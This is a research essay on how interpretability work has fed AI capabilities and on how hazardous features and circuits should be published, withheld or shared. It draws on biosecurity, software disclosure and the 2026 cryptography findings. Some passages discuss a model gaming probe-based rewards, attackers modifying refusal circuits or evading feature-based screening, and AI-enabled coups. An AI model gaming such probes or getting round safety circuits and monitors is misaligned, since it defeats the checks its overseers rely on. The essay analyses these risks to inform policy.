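The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) traces this solution to the finding that sinks act as a nearly constant bias on a head's output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in two open-weight models and compares it to attention sinks, but does not report how much the term helped.

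Qiu, Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested a different solution in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They added a gate that can shrink each head's output towards zero. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. In a smaller model trained on much more text, it rose only from 59.1% to 59.6%, but the gate also made training more stable. Qwen 3.5 has such gates in its full attention layers.

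However, Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by training and comparing more than 30 variants. They studied the models' internals mainly to explain why that gate worked. The explanation could help later designers choose what to try, but most of the discovery came from trial and error.

### An algorithm extracted from a cell model

H3's designers used an idea from interpretability to build something new. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, instead copied part of scGPT, a trained model of gene activity in single cells, and used it as a separate program. Kendiukhov found that scGPT's attention heads encode a compact map of how stem cells develop into different kinds of blood cell, and turned this map into an algorithm in three steps:

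1. Copy tables of weights from scGPT's attention heads without changing them. Multiplying a cell's readings for 1,200 genes by these tables gives a new list of numbers.
2. Train a small adaptor to reduce that list to 10 numbers, so that cells at similar stages of development end up close together.
3. Train a very small classifier on the 10 numbers for each task, such as telling two types of immune cell apart.

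The usual approach is to run every cell through scGPT and train a larger classifier on the resulting embeddings. Kendiukhov compared the algorithm with this approach and with a classifier that used the gene readings directly.

| | Extracted algorithm | Classifier on scGPT embeddings | Classifier on gene readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained per task | 5 to 170 | About 175,000 | 77,000 to 164,000 |
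| Time for the whole test | 3.4 minutes | 118 minutes | 27 to 40 minutes |
| Size | 5.9 MB | About 400 MB | Under 1 MB |
| Accuracy against the extracted algorithm, on 8 measures | – | Worse on 6, better on none | Worse on 3, better on 2 |

The algorithm was 34.5 times faster than the classifier that used embeddings, largely because it avoided running about 140,000 cells through scGPT. It also put cells in developmental order better than several established tools. An earlier version combined several heads and took up 17.5 MB. Using only one head reduced the size to 5.9 MB with no significant loss of accuracy. Compressing it further, to 0.73 MB, made it significantly worse on five of the eight measures.

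The advantage over a classifier that never used scGPT is much smaller. The adaptor also learned from a tree of cell development that biologists had already mapped, so not all of the information in the algorithm came from the model. It worked on two outside datasets but failed on a small one from lung tissue. The main comparison repeatedly used the same 15 test donors.

Kendiukhov has warned that similar steps could make language models more capable. Researchers might find the circuit a model uses for planning, discover that most of it is redundant, and publish a compact version. Other developers could then build that version into their next model, or give more capacity to the parts that are not redundant. Kendiukhov cited this risk as one reason for working on biological models instead.

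The scGPT result supports the first part of this warning, that useful knowledge can be contained in a small part of a model and work outside it, but gives little support to the rest. The extracted tables perform a single multiplication, while planning in a language model probably involves many layers and many tokens. Kendiukhov could also check the map against known biology, but nobody has a similar diagram of how a model should plan. The extraction produced a good specialised tool but did not improve scGPT itself. More direct evidence would be a language model that trains faster or performs better because its developers started it with a circuit extracted from another model.

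### Using readings of internals as a training signal

Researchers can also use a model's internals to improve its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. It is harder to reward a model for getting its facts right in a long answer, because checking each claim is slow and expensive.

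In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to do this checking more cheaply. They used a stronger model with web search to label claims written by a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, then trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations which claims were false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward.

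The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for 35 percentage points of this, and also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 10 came from changes that lasted when the model wrote without the probes. The same stronger model labelled the training data and graded the results, so its mistakes could have affected both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

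The training did not make Gemma more capable in general. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and most other scores hardly changed. The possible advance is a cheaper reward. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimated that using the stronger model would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own ratings at choosing among 256 possible corrections. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of the corrections that its ratings did not reflect.

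If this worked for other tasks that are hard to check, it could become a valuable way to make models more capable. But a model might learn to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said the probes were run on a frozen copy of the original model to make this harder. He did not think developers should use the technique to train frontier models yet. The interview also covered a separate Goodfire project in which removing the weights a model used to memorise facts improved the model's performance on some reasoning tasks.

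### The sceptical reply

Sceptics accept that papers cite interpretability but doubt that it has made much difference. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that it had led to no real advances, especially none that lasted as models grew. Nanda, replying to the same post, thought interpretability was reasonably far from being dangerous in this way.

At least some findings about model internals now appear to have had a lasting effect on AI development. Mamba layers work in a model with 550 billion parameters, and OpenAI and Alibaba have changed how attention works in ways that address attention sinks. The research on attention sinks could be classed as general work on model design if only the detailed study of circuits counts as interpretability. The work on induction heads meets even that narrow definition, and it contributed to Mamba.

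A more modest claim, that no major advance has depended on interpretability, still fits the evidence. Developers report larger gains from other sources:

| Change | Reported effect | Role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on attention (Qiu and colleagues) | Up to 2 points on MMLU | Mostly explained the result |
| Rewards from probes (Prasad and colleagues) | 58% fewer false claims, no general gain | Essential |
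| Artificial practice questions (NVIDIA) | 30.8% to 41.9% on GPQA, a science test | None reported |
| Artificial legal data (NVIDIA) | 64.6% to 74.7% on legal tasks | None reported |
| Longer reasoning, in a model trained with reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 56.3% to 95.8% on a mathematics competition | None reported |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable. NVIDIA also based its practice questions on the training portions of public tests, which may have taught the model the format as well as the science. The scale of training also matters. NVIDIA trained its largest model on 20 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning in many environments and training from more than ten specialised models. AI systems that write research code can speed up all of this work, including trial-and-error searches for better designs.

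The public record may understate what interpretability has contributed. Guests from Goodfire said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the company holds back some research for commercial and safety reasons. Researchers also rarely publish failures, so nobody can calculate how often interpretability ideas succeed compared with other ideas.

The sceptical argument also raises a problem for people who defend interpretability as safety research. Another commenter on the H3 post pointed out that the field had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. Prasad and colleagues' result could count as both kinds of improvement, since a model that makes fewer false claims is safer and more useful.

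### AI agents that run the experiments

Extracting knowledge from a model takes a lot of skilled work, which has probably limited its effect on AI development. AI agents can now do some of that work. Kendiukhov used one AI system to propose and run experiments on scGPT and another to try to reject the results. The two systems tested dozens of ideas about what the model might encode in its 96 attention heads, and the map of blood-cell development was the first to pass every test. Mechanist, which automates similar work, has already improved models' capabilities.

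When searching takes less effort, researchers can try more ideas, and more wrong ones will pass by luck unless the tests become stricter. Suppose agents try 40 ideas that are all wrong, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 - 0.95^40, or about 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, this falls to about 4%. Kendiukhov set a threshold of 0.1% for one of the main statistical tests, required ideas to pass several others, and did the later checks, extraction and interpretation without the automated system.

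Agents therefore help more with finding candidates than with confirming them. This difference matters less for capability insights than for biology, because an agent can test a possible improvement on a small language model without a laboratory. Results from small models can still be misleading, because many improvements shrink or disappear at larger scales. Confirming that an improvement holds at those scales takes far more computing power, which most interpretability researchers do not have.

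## How dangerous features and circuits should be published or withheld

Interpretability researchers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Conferences ask them about misuse, but the questions are better suited to releasing a model or dataset than to publishing a fact found inside a model.

### What researchers do now

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper. In it, authors report what safeguards they put in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and whether they discuss the harm their work could do to society. They can answer that a question does not apply.

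Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave that answer to both questions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, gave it to the question about safeguards, saying that a paper about interpretability posed no such risk. But in their answer about harm to society, they mentioned that people might use interpretability findings to modify the circuits behind a model's safeguards. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, wrote an ethics statement instead. They accepted that knowing more about features could help people attack models or manipulate their outputs, but thought this required only standard responsible-use practices.

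These answers are reasonable for what the papers contain. Dalili and Mahdavi studied how models represent days and months, Franco and colleagues traced how models identify which person in a sentence received something, and Bağcı and colleagues removed objects such as cakes from image captions. The checklist would work less well for a paper that reported a dangerous fact. The question about safeguards covers only the data and models that authors release, not the text of the paper. The question about harm covers the text, but to answer it authors need only discuss the harm, not decide whether to publish.

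Yu and Olson worked much closer to a real hazard. They released SAEs for three layers of RFdiffusion3 and two layers of RoseTTAFold3, along with a catalogue of the features they had linked to hazardous proteins. Their paper has no statement about misuse and does not explain why they thought the release was safe.

The release was probably justified, but readers have to work out the reasons for themselves. The hazardous proteins came from an existing list, so the catalogue names no new dangers, and steering RFdiffusion3 did not make its designs look more hazardous. The release also lets other people improve a tool for screening designs. But someone who wanted to evade such a tool would now know which features it might monitor.

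In 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reports features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, security flaws in code, and dangerous or criminal content such as making bioweapons. The paper warns against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without being able or likely to lie. Anthropic withheld other information, including the model's size and the units on some plots, "for both safety and competitive reasons".

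Those choices make sense together. A model that has read much of the internet will distinguish text about weapons from other text, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the label on such a feature. The size of a leading model may be more useful to a competitor. Outsiders also could not use the features to alter the model, because Anthropic did not release its weights.

### The parts of a finding

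Researchers can publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. A finding usually has up to five parts. The table uses the best-known feature from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, as its example.

| Part | Golden Gate Bridge example | What a reader gains | Does withholding it work if the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Train an SAE on the model's middle layer | A way to search other models | Rarely, since the main methods are public |
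| Label | "Golden Gate Bridge" | Knowledge of what to look for | Until someone else finds the feature |
| Coordinates | The feature's number in the SAE and its direction | A way to detect or change the feature | Briefly, if people know the label |
| Examples | Passages that activate the feature most | A check on the label, and the material itself | Partly, since anyone can run their own inputs |
| Scientific claim | None | Something to use without the model | Until someone else works it out |

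Withholding a general method hurts the field a lot and gains little. Franco and colleagues' technique traces a circuit from a single run of a model, without training a second network, and their code is public. Yu and Olson trained each of their SAEs on one graphics processor. A team that withholds a feature it found in an open-weight model should therefore assume that others have the resources to repeat the search.

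Publishing a feature's label, even one only a few words long, can save other people most of the work of finding the feature. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 groups are studying the same open-weight model, and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular feature within a year. The chance that none of them notices it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If a published label raises each group's chance to 20%, the chance that none of them notices it falls to 0.8^20, or about 1%.

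Labels can also be wrong. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A feature labeled "bioweapons" might likewise respond mostly to ordinary microbiology. Publishing that label could cause alarm or send people looking for hazardous knowledge that isn't there.

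If a model's weights are public, anyone with a feature's direction can check when the feature is active and can strengthen or weaken it. Defenders need these directions too. For example, PISCES, a method described by Barez and colleagues, finds the SAE features for an unwanted concept, identifies the weights that add those features to the model's activations, and edits the weights to remove the features.

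If a team withholds a feature's coordinates, other people can often recover them by training their own sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bağcı and colleagues trained an SAE designed for stability three times on the same data, and the concepts it found were about 87% similar on average between runs. They used an image model, so the figure may differ for protein or language models. A new run will give the feature a different number in the dictionary but may find nearly the same direction.

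A team might instead delete the dangerous feature from an SAE and release the rest. This is hard because SAEs tend to split one concept across many dictionary items. Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 items in one SAE that responded to the names of months. If a hazardous concept were split similarly, deleting the most obvious item would leave the others.

A circuit's coordinates are a list of its components and the connections between them, and they may apply only to certain inputs. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 used distinctly different circuits for the same task depending on the order of the names in the sentence. Publishing the circuit behind one refusal might therefore help attackers less than the publisher feared, but a developer who repaired only that circuit might leave others open to attack.

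As examples of each feature, Anthropic shows passages from the 20 that activate it most strongly, and readers can open a larger sample. For a dangerous topic, they could contain instructions. In a protein model the examples are proteins, which may all be in public databases already. The grouping can still be sensitive, because if the proteins share an unrecognised harmful property, anyone who studies what they have in common can discover it.

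**The scientific claim** is usually the most dangerous part, because people can use it without the model, as with Goodfire's link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease. It is easy to leave out of a paper, but this does little good if the paper includes the label and examples, since a specialist could probably reconstruct the claim from them.

### Earlier attempts to withhold part of a result

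Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

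The redaction plan depended on a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody had one ready. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full within three months. By then the dispute had been in the news around the world, so redaction had drawn attention to the details while only delaying their release.

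Wittmann and colleagues studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Using AI design tools, they rewrote known harmful proteins on a computer and found that the software missed many of the new versions. They worked privately with the software's makers to improve it, then published the general result in *Science* in 2025. Before publishing, they set up controlled access to the sensitive data and code, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds and gives only to people it has vetted.

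In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers say they gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. They believe this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The arrangement solved the practical problem that had defeated the H5N1 plan. The case was also easier, because software makers could act on the finding. They reduced the danger before the public heard about it, though the improved software still missed some of the rewritten proteins.

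Vetting applicants is the weak point of managed access. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You recalls representing the FBI in the group that wrote the US government's 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders. The group had to consider both what people were ordering and why, but it had more expertise on the sequences and did much less about the customers' intentions. Anyone who runs managed access to a dangerous feature will have the same difficulty, because an applicant's job and employer are easier to check than their motives.

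### Tiers for biological data

Some researchers want to apply managed access to data before anyone trains a model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public.

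For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. Only outputs that passed a risk check could leave. If researchers trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take its weights out.

The proposal is untested, though Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed it. A companion proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), sets risk levels for the tools themselves and suggests ways to verify who is using them. Jaime Yassif, who works on technology governance, says experts increasingly support managed access to high-risk data, such as information about human pathogens that developers could use to train new models.

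A system of tiers could also suit findings about model internals, with some changes. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer that secure environments store derived data, such as embeddings, instead of raw sequences where possible. This reduces what users can see, but they can still probe embeddings, so one change should be to put embeddings through the same check as the sequences they came from.

Second, the tier of a model's training data doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its features are. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data gives a model abilities closely related to what the data contains. They acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses spread or survive, and that they would have to revise the tiers if models generalised well enough from limited kinds of data. Since a dangerous discovery could come from unrestricted data, someone would have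 to judge the discovery itself.

### Software flaws

Computer security researchers have an established way to publish dangerous findings. Someone who discovers a flaw tells the company responsible, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

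Secrets are hard to keep even for a few months. In June 2017, researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason, and the announcement came six days early. The delay still gave engineers about seven months to prepare.

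Coordinated disclosure suits a weakness in the safeguards of a model that people can use only through its developer, because the developer can update every copy at once. It is less suitable for an open-weight model, since people who have downloaded the old version can keep it. If the finding is a fact about biology, the only things to fix may be defenses such as screening software, vaccines and diagnostic tests.

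### A procedure for deciding

No conference or journal is known to have a procedure designed for features and circuits. The procedure proposed below combines elements of the precedents above, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Compare the finding with what is already public.** If it would not help anyone cause serious harm, or adds nothing to open sources, publish all of it and stop.
2. **Ask an outsider before telling anyone else.** The reviewer should understand the hazard and have nothing to gain from publication. This has to happen before a preprint, a talk or the release of an SAE.
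3. **Find out who could reduce the danger.** If a developer, screening company or health agency can act, tell them privately and agree on a deadline.
4. **Estimate how long others would need to repeat the work.** If the weights are public and the analysis is cheap, assume that secrecy will last months and use the time for step 3.
5. **Release the parts separately.** Publish the method, demonstrated on harmless features. For every other part, check what a specialist could reconstruct from it in combination with the rest.
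6. **Arrange managed access to what remains before publishing.** Set a date to review the restrictions, and say what would end them sooner.

The first example is the ESM-2 feature that led Simon and Zou to a missing database label for an ordinary part of a protein. Nobody could do harm with this finding, so the procedure ends at step 1. The researchers can publish the label, the coordinates and the examples, and database curators can correct the entry. Most findings should be this easy, and a procedure that made researchers consult a reviewer about each of ESMC's 16,384 features would be useless.

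Suppose a team studying an open-weight protein model finds a feature that is active on several known hazardous proteins and on a group of proteins that no hazard list includes. The team suspects that this group shares an unrecognised harmful property. Existing sources do not mention such a property, so the team takes the finding to an outside reviewer.

The reviewer cannot be sure the property is real, and the team should not make the proteins to find out. Screening companies can add the group to their lists without that certainty. If the suspicion is wrong, they will run some extra checks on harmless orders. The team gives them 90 days. Training a similar SAE takes only one graphics processor, so a much longer delay would be risky.

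The team then publishes its method and overall accuracy figures, using harmless features as examples. It withholds the label, examples and suspected property of the feature in question. It also withholds the SAE, because the feature might be split across many items the team has not identified. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the withheld material, and the reviewer reconsiders the restrictions after a year. If the team had already released the SAE, it could withhold only its interpretation, and the warning to screening companies would be more urgent.

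The procedure is less useful when nobody can reduce the danger, because the team then has no one to tell in step 3. It must choose between publishing, which it cannot undo, and keeping a secret that will probably get out. Delay still has some value, particularly if it gives governments time to prepare, but there is no natural deadline.

### Objections

The H5N1 dispute is good evidence that redaction attracts attention. Stating in a paper that one feature has been removed would invite people to look for it. The team could avoid this by not mentioning the omission, but then other researchers would not know that the results were incomplete, and nobody could challenge the decision. Conferences could partly solve this by publishing a yearly count of withheld findings without naming the papers or models.

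**Redaction hinders defenders.** *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a supporter of the data tiers, points out that the tiers might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, which scientists around the world needed quickly to develop vaccines and treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would help only after officials had recognised the outbreak, and the first weeks matter most. Scientists also could not ask for a withheld finding if they did not know it existed, so whoever holds it would have to contact the people who need it.

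**Authors judge their own work.** Researchers need to publish, which gives them a reason to judge a finding harmless. As Beren warned, they may also gain prestige by claiming that it is dangerous. Even without either motive, their judgments can be inconsistent. Franco and colleagues, for example, wrote both that their work posed no risk of misuse and that someone might use such work against safeguards. Conjecture's secrecy policy required outsiders to approve a project's release. The procedure above also relies on an outsider, but only if the authors recognise at step 1 that they need one.

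Conferences could reduce this problem by asking about dangerous findings as well as data and models, and by having a specialist check a sample of the answers. That check would often come too late, since many researchers post their papers online before a conference reviews them. Universities and companies would have to ask the same question earlier, when a team decides to write up its findings.

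## Who should control insights that only one developer holds

Publication rules apply when researchers want to share their findings. But a developer can study a model that nobody else has, tell no one, and use what it learns. A private network for sharing insights would not solve this, because a developer that wants to keep an advantage has no reason to join.

### Exclusive knowledge as a source of power

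An insight about training helps a developer most while its rivals lack it. If a company with a fifth of the computing power used by leading developers discovers a method that makes its computers three times as productive, its effective share rises from 20% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Once the others learn the method, its share falls back to 20%, although everyone can now build stronger models. By contrast, spreading a dangerous fact about a pathogen gives more people the means to cause harm without taking anything away from those who already had it.

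Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. One danger they identify is that a few people could gain exclusive access to these abilities if one AI project pulls ahead of the rest, or if a few people inside a leading project control what it has built. The summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies.

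Davidson and colleagues are writing about access to AI systems, which can do the work themselves. An insight read from a model's internals is a weaker source of power because people still have to understand and apply it. It is also harder to confine, since a departing employee can remember it. But an insight about training could help a developer build the systems that Davidson and colleagues worry about. No major advance is known to have depended on interpretability so far, so this concern is mostly about future models.

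Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer could use its most advanced model internally to speed up its research without the public or the government knowing how capable the model was. Anything the developer's staff learned from the model's internals could also help with that research.

### Why safeguards against misuse do not help

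Refusal training and answer filters restrict customers but not staff with access to the weights, and the company's leaders decide who has that access. Better computer security protects the public from thieves, but it can also make the problem worse by preserving the company's exclusive hold on the knowledge.

A model's refusals can constrain a company's leaders to some extent. An executive who wanted a model's help with a coup would need a version that did not refuse, and the company could require several people to approve its use. Refusals work less well as a safeguard for knowledge read from internals, because recording activations does not require the model's cooperation. A company could log every use of a probe or SAE on its most capable models and require a second person's approval, but leaders who can write such rules can usually change them. Filtering the training data would keep known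 hazards from both the developer and its customers, but developers can't filter for an insight that nobody has had yet.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to increase oversight of these projects and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Of these measures, sharing would do the most to prevent one developer from being the only holder of an insight, because a second group could then study the same model. If the insight concerns capabilities, a second holder limits the first one's power. But sharing would also give more people the chance to extract dangerous biological knowledge, and a second holder of a weapons-relevant fact is mainly another possible source of a leak.

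### How long a developer keeps an insight to itself

Rivals may find the same thing before the holder can gain much from it. Suppose n rivals are looking, and each independently has a probability p of finding the insight in any month. The average time until the first of them succeeds is:

average wait in months = 1 / [1 - (1 - p)^n]

If five rivals each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given month, the probability that at least one succeeds that month is 1 - 0.9^5, or about 41%, so the average wait is about 2.4 months. With one rival, the average wait is 10 months.

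| Rivals | Monthly chance for each | Average wait | Chance that nobody has found it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2.4 months | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 months | 28% |
| 5 | 1% | 20.4 months | 55% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 months | 89% |

The difficulty of the discovery matters as much as the number of rivals, and people outside the developer have little idea how difficult it was. Suppose five rivals each have a 10% chance of making the same discovery in any month. The expected wait until one of them does is 2.4 months. If instead there is an even chance that all five have a 19% monthly chance or that all five have a 1% chance, the average is still 10%, but the expected wait rises to about 11 months because the wait is so long in the 1% case.

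The model also leaves out secrecy. It estimates the time until a second organisation has the insight, which may be long before the public does. If rivals hide their discoveries from one another, each rival still takes 10 months on average, however many others are looking. Leaks and theft would shorten the wait. A 5% monthly chance of a leak to the only rival would cut the average from 10 months to about 7.

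Developers also have unequal computing power. If an insight can be read only from a model as capable as the leader's, rivals have to train one first. If that takes six months, the average wait for five rivals rises from 2.4 months to 8.4.

The most serious omission is that insights can build on each other. Suppose a developer uses each insight to find another within two months, and a rival working alone needs 10 months to match each one in turn. After two years, the developer has found 12 more and the rival has matched two or three. Five rivals that shared everything would have matched about 10. A developer could therefore stay ahead for years without keeping any single insight to itself for long.

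Cryptography offers real examples of exclusive knowledge. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what was essentially the RSA encryption system. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered it independently in 1977, and GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997. IBM researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. The first secret lasted about four years and the second about 16, much longer than the model's 2.4 months, but few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and none had AI systems to search for such methods.

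### The cryptography findings of 2026

The closest real case to an exclusive insight from inside a model also comes from cryptography. The findings came from work AI models did, not from people reading the models' internals. The companies have not published their methods for the most sensitive results, but they say the results came from testing what unreleased models could do, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) also credits those models. The case is still useful because a few developers held knowledge that could harm other people and had to decide whom to tell.

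Anthropic had published some results of this kind without much difficulty. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured lattices, the type used in several US standards. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group found that the attack needs far too much computation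 to break the current standards. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to these standards because a quantum computer could break existing systems much more easily.

Even this short period of secrecy did not hold completely. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers who knew about the result in advance, posted a hash of the paper's title, a string computed from the title that would later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that speculation about AI and encryption was already circulating online when the panel was formed.

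On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed separate, more sensitive discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the announcements were hard to reconcile. Three agencies, including the NSA, said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a notice of its own, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. People outside the government and the companies could not check either description.

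Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact discovery dates. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

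Anthropic published attacks that did not break any system in use and restricted those that might. That is a sensible rule for flaws that people can fix, and here the replacement standards already existed. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, so a bank or hospital could not tell which of its systems to replace first. The two companies had this information for their own systems, which both planned to move to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

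VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three developers had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in this area, with Google somewhat behind Anthropic and OpenAI. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, an insight of this kind may not stay with one developer for long. However, the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and outsiders cannot estimate the time between the discoveries without the dates.

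### The reported pause

The government received the findings and reportedly also tried to pause some of the research. In The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research and that all three had done so. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported the request but thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement announced no pause.

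According to the same Reuters sources, the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial models, and demanding the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when".

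*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted part of this. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and thought it essential to disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly, particularly when people need time to assess them and prepare. But she objected to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. She also saw no reason to assume that a few laboratories or one country could contain a mathematical discovery, and warned that if American companies stop looking, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses first.

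Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused this research. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning does not depend on that. Her argument is strong for cryptography, where people can replace a weak system, but it does not settle what should happen to a capability insight, because the holder's rivals can't protect themselves by installing an update.

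A pause also does not remove existing advantages. The companies keep what they found before they stopped, and the government now knows at least part of it too.

### Leaving control with the developer

The developer understands its own findings best and can act on them immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for weaknesses before releasing their models, reported them and restricted access. No law is known to have required all of this. A company also has good commercial reasons to keep a dangerous finding from leaking.

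A developer has little to gain from hiding a flaw in the internet's encryption, because it relies on that encryption too. A better training method would be a harder test of its willingness to disclose, because the developer could profit from keeping the method secret. Nobody outside the company would know what it was withholding, and its leaders would be judging whether they themselves had too much power.

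### Government control

A government can compel a company to disclose an insight or keep it secret, and in a democracy its leaders answer to voters. It may also have relevant experts. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

US law offers three precedents, none of which fits well. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. In 1978, officials imposed such orders on a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and on a voice scrambler by other inventors, then withdrew both within months after protests. The law would not cover most capability insights, because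 a developer that treats its training method as a trade secret need not apply for a patent. Restricting disclosure would also help the holder keep its advantage.

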